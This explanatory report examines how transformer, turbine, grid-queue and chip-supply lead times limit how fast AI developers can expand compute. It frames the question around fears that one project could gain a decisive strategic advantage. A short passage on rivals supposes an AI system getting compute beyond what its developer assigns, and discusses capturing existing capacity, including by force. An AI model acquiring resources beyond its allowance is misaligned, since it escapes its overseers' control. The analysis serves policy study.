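# Power grid, data-center and chip-fab lead times as limits on how fast AI rivals can expand compute

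## Why would construction times limit how fast one AI could outgrow its rivals?

AI compute is the computing capacity for training and running artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. Adding more requires chip factories, buildings and electricity supplies, and several of these take years to obtain. Those delays may limit how fast one AI system, or the company or country running it, could outgrow the others.

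The limit matters mostly because people worry about concentrated power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought a project was more likely to gain such a lead if its AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, because rivals would have no time to catch up. If more ability requires more compute, and more compute requires building power lines and chip factories, the change might take years even if people want it to happen faster.

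### What more compute buys

Training, the use of compute that people outside the industry tend to know, adjusts a model to fit a vast body of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts a recent frontier training run at about 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI rates the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at a peak of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to complete the run, and 100,000 would need about six days. In practice the run would take much longer, because chips rarely sustain their peak rate.

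The final training run took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky. Far more went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A developer with more compute can try more ideas at once.

Developers also need compute for inference, which means running a finished model. Each running copy occupies some hardware, so a developer that doubles its compute can run about twice as many copies as soon as it switches the new machines on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. The two uses have begun to overlap, since AI agents now do some of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling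 about every month.

Revenue from inference also pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

How tightly capability depends on compute is disputed. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points to a link between training compute and test scores that has held for over a decade, but grants that nobody knows whether it will continue. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution has argued that scarce chips push Chinese companies toward more efficient methods. Better algorithms and better chips let the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3,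 of late 2024, match OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 for about a tenth of the training cost. The essay replies to Villasenor that efficient developers go on to train larger models, and that companies would be selling their compute if having less were an advantage. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps, but it doesn't show that a developer needs more compute than its rivals to pass them. DeepSeek's case doesn't settle that either, because DeepSeek was catching up with a model more than a year old.

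### How much compute there is

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, so it can differ from performance on real work. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

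Companies often describe the size of their data centers in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of them provides more compute.

Chip designers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that running them all at full load would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. That includes the servers, networking and cooling around the chips, which bring the total to two and a half times the chips' own rated draw. Because chips take time to install, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one.

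If the 2.6-fold annual growth applies to all the compute ever sold, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 would have grown to about 40 million by September 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a count, and the sales estimates behind it could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The largest single site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Epoch AI, it had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1.246 GW of computing equipment, not counting cooling.

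Control of future chip production can matter more than what anyone holds today, because the compute stock, meaning all the chips installed and working at a given time, is growing so quickly. The stock tripled in 2025, so someone who owned every AI chip in the world at the start of that year and bought none afterward would have finished it with a third of the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, a tenth of everything the industry had sold through 2025.

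### From money to working compute

The first step, designing a chip, takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Most buyers skip this step by ordering a chip that already exists. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors in factories called fabs. It forms them on thin silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one finished chip. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS.

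A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging holds up the finished AI chip, so Epoch AI models the three as separate supplies, each with its own manufacturing lag. Memory was perhaps the tightest of them in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling. It also needs power from the grid, an on-site power plant, or both. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

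A good deal of this can go on at the same time. TSMC can process wafers while SK Hynix makes memory, and a builder can pour concrete while a utility strings power lines. Packaging has to wait for both wafers and memory, though, and nobody can switch on a server until it has a building and electricity. Leaving out smaller dependencies, the wait comes to

T = max(T_chips, T_building, T_power) + T_installation

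where T_chips = max(T_wafers, T_memory) + T_packaging + T_servers. The longest branch sets the date. If power takes three years and chips take one, getting the chips in six months gains nothing, and they would sit in a warehouse. Installation is the short part: the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

Each T in the formula is a lead time, the time from deciding on or ordering something to having it in use. Its length depends heavily on when you start counting, because a buyer with a reserved place in a factory's schedule has already done some of the waiting. An order to a fab with spare capacity takes only as long as the manufacturing, but if the fab is full, someone has to build another and equip it with machines from suppliers who may also be fully booked. A rich buyer can still get chips sooner by outbidding others in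 the queue, but this only changes who receives them.

### Who the rivals are

"Rivals" can mean AI systems, the companies that run them, or countries, and construction delays affect each slightly differently. An AI system owns no data centers and has only the compute its developer assigns to it, unless it finds a way to get more. Companies often don't own their data centers either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, so much of their wait is for other companies to finish building. A country's growth in compute also depends on whether it can buy the hardware at all. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. US export rules restrict what Chinese buyers can get.

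An AI company can also grow quickly without gaining much on its rivals. OpenAI's compute rose 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but much of that rise matched growth in compute worldwide. In 2025, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled, so its share of the total rose by only about a third.

A gap of that size still compounds. Epoch AI works through a case in which two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Soon after that, they have no more of other people's compute to take over and can grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Construction times limit total compute directly, but they limit one party's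 share only to the extent that they stop it from taking more of the compute that exists or is being built.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that construction times would keep any one AI from racing away can be written as four premises:

1. Outgrowing rivals takes much more compute.
2. More compute takes new physical plant.
3. New plant takes years.
4. The contest therefore moves slowly enough for people to follow.

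A developer could get around construction delays by improving its software. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. A crude measure of a developer's position is its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. By that measure, a developer that makes its methods five times as efficient, and keeps them secret, gains as much on its rivals as if it had built five times the hardware, without any new construction.

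Capacity capture is a way to get more compute without building new facilities. It means gaining control of existing compute, or of the existing means to make it, by contract, purchase, state order or force. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which had been running since 2024. The deal increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute without adding to the total. Gains from capture also multiply with gains from software, so three times the compute with methods three times as efficient gives a ninefold gain without any construction.

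Faster building counts against the third premise, that new facilities take years to build, and there is already some evidence of it. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days after being told it would take two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. But the chips in those data centers came from existing fabs, and building a data center quickly doesn't show that anyone could build a fab or a power plant as quickly. Advanced AI might speed up the design, permitting and construction of all three.

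The fourth premise includes a separate claim, that years are long enough. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 despite all these delays, so a contest limited by the pace of construction could still change a great deal between one budget and the next. Construction does make expansion visible. Epoch AI identifies large data centers on satellite images by the cooling equipment around them, and by September 2026 it was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Those images would not show a new algorithm or a change in who rents an existing building.

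## How long does it take to connect a data center to the grid?

An interconnection queue is a list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to connect to an electricity grid. Power plants wait in one kind of queue, and data centers, factories and other large electricity users wait in another. People often confuse the two. The five-year wait often cited in discussions of AI and electricity is for power plants. A data center may wait less or more than that, depending largely on how much spare capacity the nearby power lines and substations have.

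The queues affect each other. A data center doesn't need a new power plant if existing plants have spare capacity. But as more data centers connect, that capacity runs out, and later ones have to wait for new plants too.

### Power plants waiting to supply the grid

A company that wants to build a gas plant sends an interconnection request to the regional grid operator or the local utility, whose engineers model the grid with the plant running and look for equipment that would overload. They then work out which upgrades the grid needs and how much the company has to pay toward them. If the company accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The company builds its plant, the utility builds the upgrades, and the plant starts commercial operation. Most projects withdraw before reaching that point, according to *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey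 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

Withdrawals cause much of the waiting. Grid operators traditionally studied requests in order of arrival, assuming that the projects ahead would be built. When one of those projects withdrew, engineers had to redo the studies for the projects behind it, and a developer could end up paying alone for an upgrade it had expected to share. Some of those developers then withdrew too, which led to more studies.

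The lab's newest edition, of July 2026, counted 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries waiting to connect in the United States, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Of the capacity that developers requested to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. In 2025 the median time was well over three years from request to signed agreement, and more than five years from request to operation. Plants completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from request to operation, up from 22 months for those completed in 2008.

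Other counts of the 2025 median are close to this. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts it at 60 months. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, which collects the lab's data, gives 5.5 years (66 months), falling to 4.8 years (about 58 months) for plants finished in the first half of 2026. Missing records may explain some of the difference, since the lab's previous edition had no start date for about a quarter of operating plants.

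The five years in these figures include the time developers spend on financing and construction as well as paperwork. The figures leave out every project that withdrew. A plant finished in 2025 joined the queue around 2020, under rules that have since changed.

PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, now has its first group of requests under the new rules. By August 2026 the requests totaled 206 GW, about half of it gas, according to Interconnection.fyi. Around 60% of that capacity has a proposed start date in 2030 or 2031. More than 60% of the previous group's capacity had dropped out, and if this group shrinks at the same rate, about 80 GW would remain.

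The shortage is already affecting data centers in PJM's region. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. Its auction for 2028–29 fell 6.8 GW short of what PJM needs for reliability, even though prices reached the maximum allowed for the third year in a row. The auction drew only about half a gigawatt of new capacity. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers.

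### Data centers waiting to draw power

In PJM's region, data centers apply to their local utility for a connection, so PJM's own queue figures cover power plants. More data on large users is available in Texas, where ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, keeps a separate list of sites requesting at least 75 megawatts (MW), or 0.075 GW.

ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time, and, as with power plants, each new data center could invalidate the studies of projects further along. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process that studies all eligible projects together, starting with a group ERCOT (2026) calls Batch Zero. Projects that have already been studied enough can keep the capacity set aside for them. Other eligible projects might get all the power they asked for, some of it, or none until a later batch.

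For a 100 MW data center with no capacity set aside, the timetable looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | The developer submits its earlier studies and a computer model of how the site will behave electrically |
| September 2026 | ERCOT provisionally decides which projects are in the batch |
| April 2027 | ERCOT tells the developer how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 |
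| June 2027 | The developer puts up financial security and proves that it controls the land |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT publishes the plan for new transmission equipment |
| 2028 to 2032 | Power becomes available, possibly in steps |

Developers therefore wait about a year and a half to six years from July 2026, in addition to the time taken by the earlier studies. A developer that missed the deadline has to wait for the next batch, which opens to applications in summer 2027.

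A finished site still needs ERCOT's approval to energize, meaning to start drawing power. Before approving it, ERCOT must include the site in a quarterly check that the grid will stay stable. ERCOT expected its August 2026 check to cover six sites with a combined demand of about 2 GW, and projected that they would energize in the first quarter of 2027. This last stage alone can take more than half a year.

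Some of the delay comes from the applicants. In an August 2026 presentation to the state's utility commission, ERCOT reported that only about 18% of the 290 computer models it had reviewed were acceptable when first submitted. Developers then had 24 days to fix the rest.

### Why the queue is larger than what developers will build

In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of requests from large users to connect to the Texas grid, about 90% of it from data centers (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). These projects will not all be built in Texas. Their total is more than five times the grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. The data centers' share is about 14 times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates all AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would draw at full load.

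Applying for a connection costs little compared with what the connection is worth, so developers apply for more than they need. A company that wants one 500 MW data center may file requests in several places and build wherever it can get power first. Different developers may also compete to host the same AI company. If three of them each apply for 500 MW at two sites, the queue shows 3,000 MW for a single 500 MW building. ERCOT now asks developers to disclose any substantially similar requests they have made.

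The queue shrinks quickly once applicants have to submit studies and computer models. By late July, about 274 GW of requests had no study that qualified them for Batch Zero, and another 20 GW had a study but no computer model. About 205 GW remained eligible, still more than twice the record peak demand. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that a developer has customers or money.

Very little of the load in the queue is operating yet. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) separates sites with approval to energize from those that are fully operational, and measures the operating ones by the most power they have ever drawn. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (2026) puts the March totals at about 410 GW requested, 9.0 GW approved and 3.9 GW operating. Most of the requests are recent, so the operating total doesn't show what share will eventually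 succeed. If only 13% of the 474 GW went ahead, the same share as for power plants, that would still be 62 GW, nearly three-quarters of the record peak. A queue full of speculative projects can therefore still contain more real demand than the grid can quickly serve.

### Transformers, switchgear and power lines

A site with permission to connect still needs the equipment, and large power transformers are among the slowest items to get. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and because the energy lost as heat rises with the square of the current, the line loses only a hundredth as much. Long-distance lines therefore run at hundreds of thousands of volts. That is far too high for a data center's equipment, so transformers in a substation lower it. Power plants need generator step-up transformers, which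 raise the voltage before the electricity leaves the plant.

A data center's substation needs power transformers, which had an average lead time of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Lead time is measured from when the manufacturer receives the order. The report gives a longer average of 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, but the substation doesn't need that type.

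The average lead time for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The wait for power transformers fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, but there is little sign that the shortage has ended. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the lead time for high-capacity units at up to four years.

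Few factories can make the largest transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tons and are usually designed for a particular site. The factories need special steel, workers trained to wind the coils, and halls for testing the finished machines at very high voltage. Before building another factory, a company also has to believe that demand will last long enough to pay for it. US demand for substation transformers grew 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for step-up units grew 274%. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30% short. It also expected imports to provide about 80% of US supply, according to Enlit World.

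Switchgear, the breakers and switches that cut off a circuit when something goes wrong, took an average of 44 weeks. New transmission lines usually take much longer because the builder needs land rights along the entire route and often permits from several authorities. A long line in the United States can take a decade, so a data center that needs one can wait years longer than one beside a substation with spare capacity.

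These waits can overlap if the developer orders its transformer before it knows whether it can connect. In the Texas example, a developer that ordered when it entered the batch in July 2026 would receive the transformer around December 2028, assuming a 128-week wait. If it ordered at the commitment deadline in June 2027, the transformer would arrive around December 2029. Ordering early saves a year, but the developer may end up with an expensive transformer it has no permission to use. A company with many sites can take that risk more easily because it may be able to use the transformer elsewhere.

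### What regulators have changed

The main federal reform applies to power plants. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered grid operators to study connection requests in groups and prioritize projects that are ready to build over those that applied earlier. Developers now pay larger deposits and must control 90% of the land for a project before they apply. Grid operators face financial penalties for late studies.

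PJM, which had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022, required the developers of hundreds of older projects to reapply. In May 2026 it removed 353 projects whose developers had not done so, with a combined capacity of 43 GW. Nationwide, developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those who withdrew in 2024. Earlier withdrawals mean that others spend less time planning around projects that won't be built. It is too early to tell how much sooner the remaining projects will finish, because most of the plants now coming online applied before the reforms.

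FERC has also approved a fast track for power projects in PJM. According to Clean Power Press (2026), it admits up to ten projects a year that have state backing, can supply at least 250 MW and can start operating within three years. PJM expects them to get an agreement in about ten months. The program expires at the end of 2027. Ten projects at the minimum size would add only 2.5 GW, so the program would need larger plants to reduce PJM's shortage much.

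States and local utilities have traditionally set the rules for connecting large users. FERC began taking a larger role in 2026 and scheduled a ruling on large users for June 18. In one of the first responses to FERC, the Midwestern grid operator MISO announced on July 20 that it would create a faster study process for large users and the power plants dedicated to them, and offer a service that doesn't guarantee power at all times.

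Texas has gone further, though not always toward faster connections. Its 2025 Senate Bill 6 was partly a response to data centers that wanted to connect directly to existing power plants. ERCOT must make sure these arrangements don't take electricity the rest of the grid needs in an emergency. The restriction applies only to plants that existed before September 2025, which gives data centers a reason to arrange for new ones.

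On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the utility commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers in the connection process before letting them proceed. ERCOT stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines approval to energize. Seventeen sites had finished every other step and were expected to energize by the end of the year. Together they would have drawn up to 6.6 GW within five years. The pause did not apply to sites below 75 MW, and ERCOT continued some of the paperwork for larger ones. On September 3, ERCOT issued provisional decisions on who was in the batch (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026).

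ERCOT is due to report on the audit on December 10, 2026, a week before the commission meets. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the pause could also delay ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment. If the audit removes projects that were never going to be built, the remaining ones may connect sooner. But it only delays the seventeen finished sites, and faster construction would not have prevented that.

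### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

Grids need enough equipment for the hours of highest demand, so much of that equipment has spare capacity at other times. A large user can sometimes connect before an upgrade if it agrees to use less power when the grid is busy. Suppose a substation can carry 1,000 MW, and the homes and businesses around it use 950 MW on the hottest afternoons but never more than 800 MW at other times. The substation can supply a new data center with only 50 MW around the clock, but it can supply 200 MW the rest of the time if the operator agrees to cut back to 50 MW on those afternoons.

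If those afternoons add up to 88 hours, about 1% of the year, the larger data center loses less than 1% of its annual electricity by dropping to 50 MW each time. That seems a small loss in exchange for connecting years earlier. The cuts may still be awkward if the data center serves customers, because a developer can pause a training run more easily than it can turn away paying customers on a hot afternoon. On-site batteries or generators could cover some of the shortfall.

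ERCOT offers two such arrangements. In one, ERCOT can automatically reduce the data center's power use when nearby lines are congested, and in return the data center can use part of the grid before the full upgrades are ready. In the other, the data center builds its own power supply and needs less capacity from the grid. The gain from either depends on location. Where demand is high all day or no line exists, agreeing to cut back for a few hours frees very little capacity.

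Power plants provide some evidence on whether this works. Texas lets them connect without all the upgrades they would need to deliver full output at all times, and reduces their output when lines are congested. According to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary of a proposed federal bill, this saves about two years compared with the rest of the country. The bill would require other regional grid operators to offer something similar.

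Many grid operators outside Texas already offer power plants a basic service without guaranteed delivery, but it hasn't brought the benefit seen in Texas. pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026) describes an analysis of requests since 2010 in which plants outside Texas that asked for the basic service got through the process little faster than those that asked for the full one. Tyler Norris and Dalia Patino-Echeverri, then both at Duke University, thought a likely reason was that grid operators studied both kinds of request in much the same way and often charged comparable amounts for upgrades. The same could happen to data centers, because agreeing to cut back their power use saves time only if the grid operator lets them connect without waiting for the upgrade.

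### What a delay costs

Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported an estimate from the energy research firm BNEF that the Texas audit could cost the affected projects up to $15 billion. Spread evenly over 49.8 GW, that is up to about $30 million for a 100 MW site. Many of those sites were far from ready to open, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of delay for a site that is full of chips and waiting for power.

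By a rough estimate, a finished 100 MW site could bring in almost $1.2 billion in a year of continuous use. This assumes that the site runs about 67,000 H100-equivalents, based on the average efficiency of AI chips sold through 2025, and that each rents for $2 an hour. A year's delay would cost the owner less than that, since it would save on electricity and might be able to install the chips elsewhere. Even so, the potential loss helps explain why developers pay for batteries, spare transformers and their own gas turbines to avoid waiting.

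A delay also sets a company back relative to its rivals. If the world's compute keeps tripling each year, a site that opens a year late with the same chips will have only a third of its planned share of that compute. The owner could use the year to switch to newer chips, but its rivals could also install newer chips.

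## How long do new power plants take, and can data centers power themselves?

A company that decided at the end of 2026 to build a large gas power plant in the United States would probably not have it running until 2031 or later. It would spend most of that time waiting for the turbine, the machine that burns the gas and drives the generator. Smaller equipment can arrive in anywhere from a few months to about two years, so many data center developers are turning to on-site generation (power made at the data center).

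### Waiting for a turbine

The simplest gas plants use only a gas turbine. A combined-cycle plant also uses the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which yields about 50% more electricity from the same gas. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has assumed in its long-range forecasts that a turbine-only plant takes two years to build and a combined-cycle plant takes three.

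Those figures apply only if the turbine arrives when the builders need it. If the turbine takes five years to arrive and another year to install and test, the plant takes six years, even if the permits and foundations are ready early. *Is the Power Project Crunch Upending the Owner—EPC Model?* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers have responded by hiring construction contractors earlier and tracking suppliers more closely. This keeps cheaper parts from adding to the delay, but the completion date still depends on when the turbine arrives.

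Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have years of work ahead. In July, GE Vernova (2026) told investors that it had 116 GW under contract and was producing at a rate of 20 GW a year. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and shipped 6 GW in the quarter to June, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. The backlog for Mitsubishi's large turbines was 35 GW, as Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, reported. Dividing each backlog by a year's output gives the implied wait:

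| Manufacturer | Backlog, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, orders and reservations | 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 years |
| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 GW | 20 GW | 2.7 years |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 24 GW | 2.9 years |
| Mitsubishi, large turbines only | 35 GW | under 26 GW | over 1.3 years |

The Mitsubishi output figure is only an upper bound. Wood Mackenzie puts the whole industry's capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Subtracting the other two companies' output leaves at most 26 GW for Mitsubishi and all smaller manufacturers combined, so Mitsubishi's actual wait is probably considerably longer than 1.3 years.

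The wait for a GE Vernova gas turbine depends mainly on how many reservations become firm orders, since reservations make up 63 GW of the company's 116 GW backlog. A customer with a reservation has paid to hold a place in the factory's schedule but hasn't yet placed a firm order. So far the reservations look solid. Customers turned 10 GW of them into firm orders in the second quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The company began that quarter with 100 GW under contract, signed another 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. With no cancellations, that would leave 117 GW, close to the reported 116 GW, so very few customers can have dropped out, whereas most projects in the grid queues withdraw. But these reservations haven't yet been through a downturn. If customers gave up half of them, the implied wait would fall to a little over four years.

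The output figure is also somewhat optimistic. GE Vernova had just reached the 20 GW rate, and its second-quarter shipments of 3 GW equal an annual rate of only 12 GW. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, it will make about 113 GW from July 2026 to the end of 2030, almost exactly what customers had already claimed. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was taking reservations for 2031 by July.

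The wait has been growing quickly. GE Vernova's total was 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and nearly doubled over the next nine months. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW in the same quarter that it shipped 6 GW, which added about four and a half months of work. Putting off an order for that quarter would therefore have delayed delivery by more than seven months.

In August, Siemens Energy executives gave lead times of three years or more. Wood Mackenzie had estimated six years in April, and *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) put delivery of new orders in 2032. Buyers who are flexible about manufacturer and model may get earlier delivery.

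Reports from the autumn show little easing in demand for gas turbines. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026 and now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). In July it had expected 125 GW. The headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests some cooling, but *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reported in November that Siemens Energy was still booking orders at a record pace.

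### Why manufacturers expand slowly

Turbine makers remember the last time they had too much capacity. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large turbines a year, while demand was about 110. That winter Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, many of them in its power business, and General Electric announced 12,000 in its own. As with transformers, a new factory pays off only if demand lasts, and forecasters disagree about whether it will. Wood Mackenzie expected orders to peak in 2026.

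The shortage is also profitable for manufacturers. ServerNews reported that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Building more factories would increase sales but lower those prices.

GE Vernova is therefore adding machinery inside its existing factories and paying for it with customers' deposits. Raising its output from 20 GW to 30 GW a year by 2030 would mean growth of about 11% a year, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity. Smaller manufacturers are entering the market too, including the Italian company Ansaldo, which has returned to the US (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

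More assembly lines help only if the parts are available. EconoTimes reports that Wood Mackenzie identified the turbine's single-crystal blades as a key bottleneck. These blades sit in gas hot enough to melt ordinary metal parts, and foundries cast each one as a single crystal because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. Few foundries can do this, and many of those also supply jet engine makers. Skilled workers are also scarce.

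### What data centers buy instead

A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators, because any machine sometimes breaks down or needs maintenance. A site that runs on one 500 MW turbine needs a second one in reserve. A site that uses 50 MW machines can run on ten and keep two or three in reserve. This smaller reserve helps offset the lower efficiency of small machines in on-site generation.

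The main choices compare roughly as follows. The prices are for equipment and basic installation, and they have been rising.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time from order to power | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or refurbished gas turbines | 5–50 MW | 1–3 years | $1,500–2,000 |
| Gas engines | 2–20 MW | 1–2 years | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | about 0.3 MW | a few months | about $3,000 |
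| Boilers with steam turbines | up to 300 MW | 2–3 years | $1,250 or more |
| Solar with batteries | any size | about 2 years | about $8,000 for round-the-clock power |

Wood Mackenzie projects that turbine prices will reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, and says turbines make up 20 to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle project. That implies $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for the whole plant.

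Many small turbines are aeroderivatives, which are adapted jet engines. In April 2026 the supplier PROENERGY announced that it would provide the data center developer Crusoe with 13 units of 50 MW each, built around overhauled engine cores of a type used on airliners. All 650 MW were due to arrive by summer 2027, a little over a year later. If Crusoe keeps two units in reserve, the other eleven could power about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of chips sold through 2025, which is more than Colossus 1 has. But the supply of these rebuilt turbines depends on how many old engines are available, and the market for used equipment is already "very, very hot," according to the chief executive of the service company EthosEnergy.

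Gas engines work much like truck or ship engines. They start quickly and are easy to add in small steps, but a gigawatt can require hundreds of them, and all need regular maintenance. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams agreed to build two plants with a mix of engines and small turbines for Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio. It planned to supply 400 MW from the second half of 2026, for about $1.6 billion. That's $4,000 per kilowatt, around twice the price of the machines, because the project also needed spare capacity and gas pipelines.

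Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they produce very little smog-forming pollution. The manufacturer Bloom Energy reported installing a system for the cloud company Oracle in 55 days. A subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power later agreed to spend $2.65 billion on about 900 MW of Bloom's fuel cells for a site in Wyoming. The cells need replacing after several years. Supply is also limited. Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's output.

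Boiler plants don't need the scarce turbine blades, because steam is far cooler than burning gas. In November 2025 the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox announced a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to supply four 300 MW plants for the data center company Applied Digital, which are planned to start operating in 2028. A boiler plant burns about 50% more gas than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same amount of electricity.

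Solar panels and batteries need no gas, but supplying a constant load takes a lot of them. Panels in a sunny part of the United States produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so 1 GW of steady power needs at least 4 GW of panels. At six acres per megawatt, they would cover almost 40 square miles. Running the load on batteries for 16 hours would take 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. A cheaper design uses solar when it can and gas generators during nights and cloudy weeks, but the developer still has to buy the generators. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials built a small solar and battery site in Nevada for about 2,000 AI processors in around four months, but it supplies only 12 MW.

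### Air permits and gas supply

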